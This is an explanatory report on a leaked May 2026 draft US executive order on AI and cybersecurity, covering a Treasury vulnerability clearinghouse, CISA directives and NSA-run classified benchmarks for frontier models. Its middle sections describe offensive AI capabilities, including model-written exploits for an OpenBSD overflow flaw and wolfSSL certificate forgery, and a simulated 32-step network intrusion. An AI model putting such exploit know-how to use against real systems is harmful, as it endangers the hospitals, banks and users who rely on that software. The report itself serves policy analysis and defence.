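# The leaked May 2026 draft of Trump's executive order on AI and cybersecurity

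## What was the draft order, and why was it written?

In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It mainly addressed the danger that new AI models would make computer systems much easier to break into. President Donald Trump planned to sign it on Thursday, May 21, but canceled the signing a few hours before. Politico published the seven-page draft the next day, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* also includes the full text, from a copy provided by someone who knew about the negotiations.

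The May draft has five numbered sections. Section 1 states the order's purpose. Section 2 covers the cyber defenses of the government and of outside bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Section 3, which drew most of the attention, describes a voluntary arrangement for AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Section 4 covers prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and Section 5 is standard legal language. The draft ends with an unfinished date, "May XX, 2026". Trump never signed this version, but on June 2 he signed a revised one, the June order, under the same title.

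### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, normally to executive departments and agencies. No statute defines the term. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, an introduction written for Congress, that an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power the president has under Article II of the Constitution or by delegation from Congress.

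A president can usually direct federal agencies, for example by telling the Treasury to set up a coordinating body or the Pentagon to design a test, so long as the work is lawful and Congress has funded it. Orders to private companies are more open to legal challenge. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a threatened strike. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Truman that power. Courts still use the framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in that case, under which a president's authority is greatest with the backing of Congress, uncertain where Congress has been silent, and weakest against the will of Congress.

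A rule requiring companies to get government approval before releasing an AI model would almost certainly need a statute to authorize it. The May draft cites none for its provisions on AI models. It opens with the usual general reference to "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", and Section 3 expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Officials could therefore offer AI companies an arrangement but could not make them accept it.

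Executive orders are easy to undo, since a later president (or the same one) can generally revoke them. According to Richards, the Office of Management and Budget usually sends a draft to the agencies concerned, Justice Department lawyers review it, and at least three drafts and three rounds of comments are common. Press reports from May 2026 refer to "the draft," but there was probably more than one.

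### What alarmed officials

The May draft names no AI company or model. Section 1 refers only to "new national security considerations" that come with advanced AI. Accounts of what triggered the order come from reporters, who broadly agree. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) dated the plans to the weeks after the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos in April. Axios' *Scoop*, published the day before the planned signing, added a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

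On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that the company had not trained specifically for hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided. People worried less about its ability to find vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could misuse) than about its ability to write exploits, the working code that misuses them. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was decent at finding vulnerabilities but rarely succeeded at writing exploits. Given flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had since patched, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the researchers repeated the experiment.

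A broader test had similar results. The researchers ran their models on about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-step scale, from a simple crash to full control of the program's execution. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third step, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step on ten separate targets, all fully patched.

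The researchers also had the model look for "zero-days", flaws that the software's own developers do not know about. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model in a short prompt to find a security vulnerability, and left it to read the code, run the program and test its guesses. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's networking code checked the end of a range of acknowledged data but not the start. An attacker could supply a start value so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and the system then treated the same number as both too low and too high. It deleted the only entry in a list, tried to write to that entry, and crashed. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it this way. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000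 in total.

Another of Mythos Preview's headline finds was less serious. It was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a very widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn the flaw into a working attack.

These figures came from Anthropic, the company that built the model. When it published them, over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so it had to withhold the details. It published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that outsiders could later check that it already had the findings. It also hired human experts, who agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of May 22, describes a larger check. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, examined 1,752 open-source flaws that the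 model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating. The two samples may not be comparable, but Mythos Preview seems to find real flaws reliably while overrating their severity more than the April figures suggested.

According to the same progress report, 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had patches. This may be the more important number for policy. Some flaws were unpatched because they had only recently been reported, but several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The report came out too late to influence the May draft, but it describes the problem addressed by one of the draft's main proposals, a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the finding and patching of software flaws.

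Anthropic set up a program to give defenders access to Mythos Preview and did not put the model on general sale. The program, described in a launch announcement also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), was meant to give defenders a head start before models of similar ability became widespread. Eleven outside organizations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic was already talking to US officials about the model, but no law required it to hold the model back or gave the government a say in who received it.

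The head start was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 around April 23, and on May 7 it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. Despite the Cyber version's name, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained it mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. In one example, ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit for a published flaw in web software. A version for verified defenders wrote one for a demonstration server but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the attack and took over a test machine.

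The capability figures therefore describe GPT-5.5 itself, which was already publicly available with standard safeguards. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability "High" in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. That is below "Critical", the level at which a model could attack many well-defended real systems without human help. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in 14 of 15 simulated network operations (93%), compared with 73% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 also kept up research campaigns against real, hardened software for days and produced credible leads, but no complete working exploit.

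On the laboratories' own evidence, Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 at turning flaws into attacks, the skill that mattered most. The two were closer in outside tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, and Mythos Preview 68.6%. GPT-5.5 also became the second model, after Mythos, to complete a 32-step simulated break-in to a company network, succeeding in two of ten attempts. That network had no active defenses, so the result is little guide to how the model would do against a well-guarded bank. But two companies had reached roughly this level within a few weeks of each other, so a policy that relied on one cautious developer would not have been enough.

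Banks were an early concern. O'Brien reports that soon after the Mythos announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting and warned them about the model's apparent ability to find weaknesses in the world's software. The meeting may help explain why the May draft gives the Treasury a surprisingly prominent role in computer security.

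### What the government already had

The government had required reports from AI developers before. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require information from companies that were building, or intended to build, the most powerful general-purpose models. Under Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), these companies had to report their training plans, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected those weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until Commerce set its own definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data.

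Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prioritize contracts and allocate materials for national defense. The May draft had no such backing from Congress. Even so, Biden's reporting rule, Section 4.2, only required companies to inform the government and gave officials no power to stop a release. Its measure was computing power, which is easy to count but only a rough guide to what a model can do.

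Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That left voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, reports that CAISI began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and that the Trump administration renamed it, dropping the word "safety". In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it. In April, after only days, the administration dismissed its new director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, and replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official.

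CAISI tests AI models under agreements with their developers. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them. On May 5, 2026, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure abilities the safeguards might hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 before its release, and according to OpenAI's system card, CAISI's experts saw only a marginal gain in hacking ability over an earlier OpenAI model.

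So much of what the May draft proposed was already happening on a small scale under a different department. But no company had to take part, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing results.

By May 11, the link to the announcement led to an error page and later to CAISI's general website, according to Rozen (2026), *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately responded to questions. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that CAISI staff were told to take the page down but not why. The removal suggests that, ten days before the planned signing, the administration had not settled how publicly CAISI should be involved, but it does not show that the agreements had lapsed.

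### The agencies and people involved

The May draft divides its work among a good many offices, and a few names come up repeatedly.

- The Treasury, under Bessent, would have formed the clearinghouse for software flaws.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Pentagon's agency for signals intelligence and code security. The draft calls the Pentagon the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.
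- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps to protect civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water. Trump had earlier cut its funding and staff significantly, as Axios pointed out.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), under Sean Cairncross, coordinates federal cybersecurity policy from within the White House.
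- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, is CAISI's parent body.
- Susie Wiles was the White House chief of staff. Agencies were to consult her on the model-testing provisions, through Cairncross.
- David Sacks, a technology investor, had been Trump's "AI and crypto czar" and the administration's best-known opponent of AI regulation. Goldman was already calling him the former czar on May 6, though Gizmodo still gave him the title after the canceled signing.

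## What did the draft do for the Pentagon, hospitals and banks?

Section 2 of the May draft, "Upgrading American Systems for Advanced AI", mostly assigns jobs to federal agencies. Each of its six clauses names an official or committee and sets a deadline counted from the day of signing. If Trump had signed on May 21, the 30-day deadlines would have fallen on June 20 and the single 60-day deadline on July 20.

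| Clause | Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems | Give priority to defending intelligence, military-command and classified systems | 30 days (June 20) |
| 2(b) | Secretary of War | Give priority to defending the Department of War's systems | 30 days (June 20) |
| 2(c) | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Release directives and guidance to protect civilian federal systems, expand services that use AI for defense, and help agencies, states, localities and critical infrastructure get security tools | 30 days (June 20) |
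| 2(d) | Secretary of the Treasury | Form the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | 30 days (June 20) |
| 2(e) | Director of the Office of Management and Budget | Find out whether existing grant programs have money for developers of AI vulnerability detection | 30 days (June 20) |
| 2(f) | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force | 60 days (July 20) |

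All six clauses are commands to federal officials. Nothing in Section 2 requires a hospital, a bank or an AI company to do anything. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, similarly read the draft as mostly the government defending itself, which they considered about as uncontroversial as policy gets.

### Orders to military and civilian agencies

Clause 2(a) covers "national security systems", which the U.S. Code defines to include systems used for intelligence work, code-making and code-breaking, commanding military forces or running weapons, and any that must stay classified. The definition also includes systems critical to military or intelligence missions, though routine payroll, finance and personnel software does not qualify on that ground. Clause 2(b) covers the Pentagon's routine software because it applies to all the department's information systems.

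Both clauses require officials to "prioritize" cyber defense by taking "appropriate and expeditious action", but neither specifies a measure to take, a standard to meet or a report to file. It would probably have been hard to show that the Pentagon had missed its deadline, and an official who already took cyber defense seriously might not have had to change anything.

The clause on civilian agencies has more force because CISA can already issue Binding Operational Directives. The statute defines such a directive as "a compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal information and systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat. Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security this power in a 2014 law. According to CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 15-01*, the directives do not apply to national security systems or to certain Pentagon and intelligence systems, which is presumably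 why the draft has separate clauses for the military.

A June directive shows the kind of demand CISA can make. On June 10, eight days after Trump signed the June order, CISA (2026) told federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them put off less dangerous ones. An agency's security staff would have to reorganize their work to comply.

CISA could not have given the same instruction to a rural hospital. The statute lets it direct only an "agency", meaning a federal one, so it has no such power over private hospitals, community banks, county water utilities or state governments. The president could not have changed this by executive order, because Congress sets the limits of that power. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that, with the June directive, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, could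 only say that the agency "strongly encourages" others to do likewise.

### What hospitals, banks and utilities would have received

Under the draft, guidance from CISA would "facilitate access to cybersecurity tools and services" for state and local authorities and for operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools could include, "where appropriate", covered frontier models, meaning AI models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold set by the government.

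This commits the government to very little. It could help a hospital get access to a tool without providing one, and the text leaves open which hospitals would qualify, who would pay and who would operate the tool. The government also had no covered models to hand out. Anthropic was deciding who could use Claude Mythos Preview, and nothing in the draft would have required it to add a hospital.

The deadlines also did not fit together well. CISA had 30 days to release its guidance, but Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to determine the threshold for a covered frontier model. CISA might therefore have had to write about access to these models a month before the agencies decided which models qualified.

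A model like Mythos Preview is also probably not what a small hospital needs most. Small hospitals run software that other companies wrote, so they can do little about a newly discovered flaw until the vendor supplies a patch. In its May progress report, Anthropic gave network defenders fairly old-fashioned advice: test and install patches faster, tighten default settings, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep thorough logs. All of this takes staff time, which the draft does not provide.

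The draft provides no money either. Only Congress can appropriate funds, and Section 5 makes the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", a standard phrase in executive orders. Clause 2(e) comes closest to funding, but it only requires the budget office to determine "whether any" grant programs have suitable money available, and the office might have found none. Any money would have gone to applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection", so it might have helped a company building a scanner but not a community bank that wanted to buy one.

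### How the clearinghouse would have worked

The clearinghouse is the most ambitious part of Section 2. The Treasury was to form it in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, and "in voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The draft describes its work in a single sentence, which the June order repeats, and lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the details "sparse". The government launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle, and some of the best criticism of the idea comes from security experts commenting on that version.

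A real flaw makes the four kinds of work listed in the sentence easier to follow. wolfSSL is an open-source library that programs use to secure their connections, and billions of devices contain it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it (CVE-2026-5194) and wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital credentials that show a website is genuine. With a forged certificate, a criminal could put up a fake bank website that looked legitimate to customers. Developers had patched the flaw by May 22, without any clearinghouse. If one had existed, the flaw would have gone through it roughly as follows.

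**Avoiding duplicate scans.** The draft's word for this is "deconflicts". Several companies now have models that can search wolfSSL's code, and these models are likely to find the same flaw at about the same time. The Linux project already has this problem. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes Torvalds, who leads the project, complaining that AI reports had made its security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. According to the project's documentation, such bugs surface across multiple researchers, "often on the same day". A clearinghouse could have members register what they are scanning and merge their findings, so that wolfSSL's maintainers receive one report per flaw.

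The clearinghouse could do this only for its members. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that researchers around the world would go on scanning whatever they liked. She thought that stopping federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans was a more realistic aim. By contrast, Linux's new rules require people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. This presumably lets later finders see that a bug has already been reported.

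Someone then has to validate the flaw by running the exploit against a clean copy of wolfSSL to see whether the library accepts a forged certificate. For Mythos Preview's findings, Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, rates its severity again, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the maintainers. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that worries about validation were "probably a bit outdated", since users of these models have become much better at separating real flaws from nonsense. He may be right about that, but Mythos Preview often overrates the severity of its findings, so someone still has to check it.

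The wolfSSL flaw would probably have gone near the top of the repair list, because the exploit worked, the library is very widely used and the obvious targets include banks. The FFmpeg flaw would have ranked lower, despite that library's huge number of users, because it would probably be hard to turn into an attack. The government might be able to improve the ranking in a way private companies can't, because its intelligence agencies have some idea of what foreign spies and criminal gangs are trying to break into and could tell maintainers which repairs to do first.

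**Distributing patches.** Maintainers take two weeks on average to write a fix for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. If the flaw is in a library like wolfSSL, the makers of products that contain the library then have to build the repaired version into their own software, and their customers have to install the update. A hospital may not know that one of its devices contains wolfSSL. Attackers can use AI to write an exploit within minutes of learning of a flaw. The security firm Mandiant found in March that patches came an average of seven days after exploits.

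The experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive saw the most promise in this last stage. A clearinghouse could warn hospitals and utilities which products are affected and what to do about them, including how to limit the danger when they cannot patch a piece of specialized equipment. The wolfSSL case also suggests that this stage matters, because private developers found and fixed the flaw on their own, but the patch protects only the devices that receive it.

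The plan also creates a risk, because a central list of serious, unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a hostile government, which could steal one database instead of attacking a thousand software projects. Moussouris called it "a juicy target". Section 3 of the draft requires confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections for AI models that developers share with the government, but the clause on the clearinghouse has no equivalent requirement.

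Others thought the clearinghouse was too weak. FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told Bessent at a Senate hearing on June 3 that a purely voluntary system would put the banking system at risk. Bessent replied that the June order differed from an earlier draft only in giving the Treasury 30 days to set up the clearinghouse, down from 90. But the May draft had already set the deadline at 30 days. Bessent may have been thinking of an older version, or may have confused the deadline with the 90 days that the May draft allowed for government access to models.

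### Why the Treasury?

The draft put the Treasury in charge of coordinating software repairs. In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, a technology industry source said it was unclear what the Treasury's "substantive expertise" in the area was. CISA and NIST have usually led the government's work on reviewing serious flaws and warning people about them. Clause 2(d) called only for CISA to be consulted and did not mention NIST.

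The objection is partly about expertise, but trust may matter more. Researchers who find a dangerous flaw hand it over only to people they trust to handle it properly. The Treasury lacks the working relationships that, as Moussouris points out, researchers and software makers have built with CISA and, over decades, with the CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded body at Carnegie Mellon University that handles vulnerability reports.

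CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* takes the choice as a sign of how important the administration considered protecting the financial sector. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, gave a similar reason on June 3 when Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, asked why CISA was not in charge. Mullin said that the biggest threats from AI came "through financial gain", and that CISA would be working with the Treasury anyway.

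This is a good reason to involve the Treasury but a weak one for having it lead. Criminals who want money also attack hospitals and utilities, which have no particular relationship with the Treasury, and much of the software concerned, including wolfSSL, has no special connection to finance. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) grants that the department knows the threats to banking systems but argues that it lacks the expertise to lead a government-wide effort.

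Another explanation is Bessent himself, who played a large part in the administration's response to Mythos, according to CSIS and to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent thought Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was moving too slowly to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system, and that the two men disagreed over who was responsible for what. Their account relies on anonymous officials, but it fits the draft, in which Bessent runs the clearinghouse and must consult Cairncross, among others.

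The plan may also have changed during drafting. On May 8, Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described a draft that would have revamped existing information-sharing programs to bring in AI companies. Two weeks later, the leaked text proposed a new body under the Treasury. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, later said he could not see why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could put more resources into existing channels.

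### CISA's cuts

Mullin's answer left out the poor condition of CISA, which is part of his department. Nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of its workforce, have left since Trump returned to office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). The administration fired some of them, and others quit.

The administration had sought deep cuts to CISA from the start. Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1,000 positions* (2025) reports that the 2026 request would have cut CISA from about 3,732 funded positions to 2,649 and its budget by nearly $500 million. Congress softened some of these cuts. For 2027 the White House proposed another cut, of $707 million according to one budget document and $361 million according to another, perhaps because the two start from different baselines. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal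 would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) notes that either cut would leave the agency with slightly more than $2 billion, down from roughly $3 billion when Trump took office.

These cuts are directly relevant to clause 2(c), under which CISA was to help states, towns and small utilities get better tools. The administration had already ended federal funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which gives state and local governments threat warnings, training and support. It had also barred those governments from using federal grants to pay for membership. In June, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), five of CISA's ten regional directors were acting directors. A rural hospital looking for the help the draft promised would probably have started with one of CISA's regional offices.

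CISA has been trying to rebuild. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September, in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, that Andersen was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, thinks the effort should have gone into rebuilding CISA all along. Congress had already given the agency the job of spreading word about software flaws, and he thinks the government should restaff it and repair its relationships with industry.

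To address the shortage of skilled people, clause 2(f) of the draft would have expanded hiring through the US Tech Force, which brings technologists into government for two-year terms. The administration set up the program last year, after it had pushed out more than 19,500 technology, data and cyber workers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM seeks cybersecurity talent to join Tech Force* (2026). The initial target was 1,000 recruits across all specialties. The program began recruiting cybersecurity specialists in April, about a month before the draft. The clause sets no hiring target and reserves no recruits for CISA.

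### Prosecuting people who use AI to break in

Section 4 of the draft is about punishment. It would have required the attorney general to "prioritize" enforcing the criminal law against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, or who uses AI during a break-in to further some other crime. It names three statutes and adds all other federal criminal laws that apply. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), explains what the three cover:

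- 18 U.S.C. 1028 is the main federal law against identity fraud.
- 18 U.S.C. 1030 is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prosecutors use against hackers.
- 18 U.S.C. 1343 covers wire fraud, meaning fraud by electronic communication.

Section 4 would at most have changed which cases federal prosecutors took up first. It creates no new offense, since only Congress can do that. Breaking into a hospital's records is already a federal crime, whether someone does it by hand or with an AI agent. The section would not have lengthened any sentence or given prosecutors more staff, and it has no deadline.

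It is also aimed at the people who carry out the break-in. This section would have created no new liability for a company whose model a stranger used to attack a bank.

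## Which models would have been covered, and who would have decided?

The May draft does not specify which AI models would have been covered. Section 3(a) would have given agencies 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Agencies would also have had to set the threshold at which a model became a "covered frontier model". The draft gives no number for the threshold, no list of models and no definition of "advanced cyber capabilities".

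The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats the draft's Section 3(a) word for word, so criticism of that section in the signed version also applies to the draft. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini thought the classified work was meant to produce the definition.

Claude Mythos Preview would almost certainly have qualified, since its skill at writing exploits prompted the order. Which other models would have qualified is guesswork, because the agencies could have set the threshold just below Mythos Preview or low enough to cover a dozen models. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a classified threshold also lets the government widen or narrow its review later without telling the public.

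### Who would have done what

| Role in Section 3 | Who |
|---|---|
| Responsible for the tests, the threshold and the voluntary framework | Secretary of the Treasury; Secretary of War, through the NSA director; Secretary of Homeland Security, through the CISA director |
| Consulted on that work | White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science adviser; the NIST director |
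| Brought in to coordinate | Other departments and agencies, "as appropriate" |
| Makes the determination | NSA director |
| Consulted on the determination | National Cyber Director; the science adviser; CISA director; other representatives of the Department of War |

The draft gives ONCD a consulting and coordinating role, although some press reports had said it would lead. The three responsible agencies consult Wiles through ONCD's director, Cairncross, and the NSA director must consult Cairncross about the determination.

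The draft gives Wiles a say in how the agencies build the tests and set the threshold, but leaves her off the separate list of those to consult on designating models. The list also omits NIST and, more surprisingly, the Treasury, which shares responsibility for the tests. CSIS nevertheless described Wiles as having a part in designating models, and took this as a sign that the White House ranked political judgment above technical expertise.

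The sentence that gives the NSA director this power is badly drafted. "Such a determination" follows a clause about determining the threshold, so read literally it means that the director sets the threshold. Most readers have taken it to mean that the director decides whether a given model has crossed it. Rosen and O’Brien read it that way in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, as does Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the director as doing both. On the literal reading, the draft never names the official who would apply the threshold to a particular model, though in practice that would probably have been the NSA director.

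There is a reasonable case for choosing the NSA. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models by attacking them. This may be unfair to CAISI, though CAISI is far smaller. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that earlier government testing had involved "a lot of hand holding" from AI companies, and that officials now felt ready to test models themselves.

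The draft mentions CAISI's parent body but not CAISI itself. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* warns that a second testing track, separate from CAISI's, could confuse developers about which agency to deal with. Others object to giving an intelligence agency the job. Representative Lori Trahan wants the work in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

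### What a cyber benchmark measures

The American tests are secret, but Britain's AI Security Institute publishes results from similar ones. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

In "capture the flag" tasks, testers hide a string of characters (the flag) in a computer system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve it. Scoring is simple because the string is either right or wrong. The institute had 95 of these narrow tasks, in four tiers of difficulty, when it tested GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch. On the harder tiers, it averaged each model's results over five runs and allowed up to 50 million tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. No model could complete any expert-level task before April 2025.

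These tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attack combines many. So the institute also built "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated break-in that GPT-5.5 later completed too. It starts with scouting a company's network, ends with taking it over, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each attempt, and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

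As in GPT-5.5's test, nobody was defending the networks, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access to them.

It would be hard to turn results like these into a legal category. The institute's later evaluation of GPT-5.5 listed Mythos Preview at 68.6% on expert tasks, compared with 73% earlier. The task sets may have differed, but a 70% threshold would have covered the model only under the earlier score. Small test sets add to the uncertainty. NIST gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 an unusually wide margin of error for cyber ability because the score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

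The model itself can also change. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. If the test had been finishing Cooling Tower, the first version would have been exempt and the second covered, even though both had the same product name. The May draft does not specify which version to test, how many tokens to allow, or whether to switch off the safeguards first.

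Tests also become outdated quickly. The institute's narrow suite had six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens. Once the best models all score near 100%, the suite can no longer be used to rank them. In February the institute estimated that the length of tasks models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Under the draft, agencies would have had to "develop and maintain" their tests, presumably for this reason, but there was no schedule for revising them.

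### Measured ability or computing power?

Biden's reporting rule instead used computing power, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers can estimate a model's total before they begin training, and anyone with the same records should get the same answer. A computing threshold can also cover models with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Mythos Preview became good at hacking through general improvement, without special training, so a rule based on scale might have flagged it before anyone knew what it could do.

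But a rule of this kind also flags large models that are bad at hacking, and it misses a small model trained to write exploits. It also cannot distinguish GPT-5.5 from GPT-5.5-Cyber, since the two differ mainly in what they refuse to do.

The draft bases its threshold directly on hacking ability, which is what officials were worried about, so it would have covered a small model that specializes in hacking but not a large, harmless one. However, developers must have a working model before it can be tested, so the result comes late, and the tests measure only what their designers chose to include. Theo Bearman, a researcher quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, wanted the designation to cover chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities, as well as the ability to speed up AI research. Under the draft, a model that could help design a pathogen but was useless at hacking would not have been covered.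 O'Brien also worried about powerful models that a company uses internally and never releases. Nothing in Section 3(a) excludes these from testing, but the voluntary framework is written for models that developers plan to release.

An ability threshold can also go out of date. In a later analysis, the AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight (downloadable) model it tested was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. A threshold fixed at Mythos Preview's level would probably soon have covered models that anyone could download, and reviewing those after release does little good. A threshold that rises as the best models improve avoids this problem, but it would cover models because they are among the best rather than because they are dangerous.

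The administration seems to have tried to combine the two. According to Axios, the framework that officials showed companies in August defined a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It did not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks." The May draft does not exclude open models.

### Should the tests and the threshold be secret?

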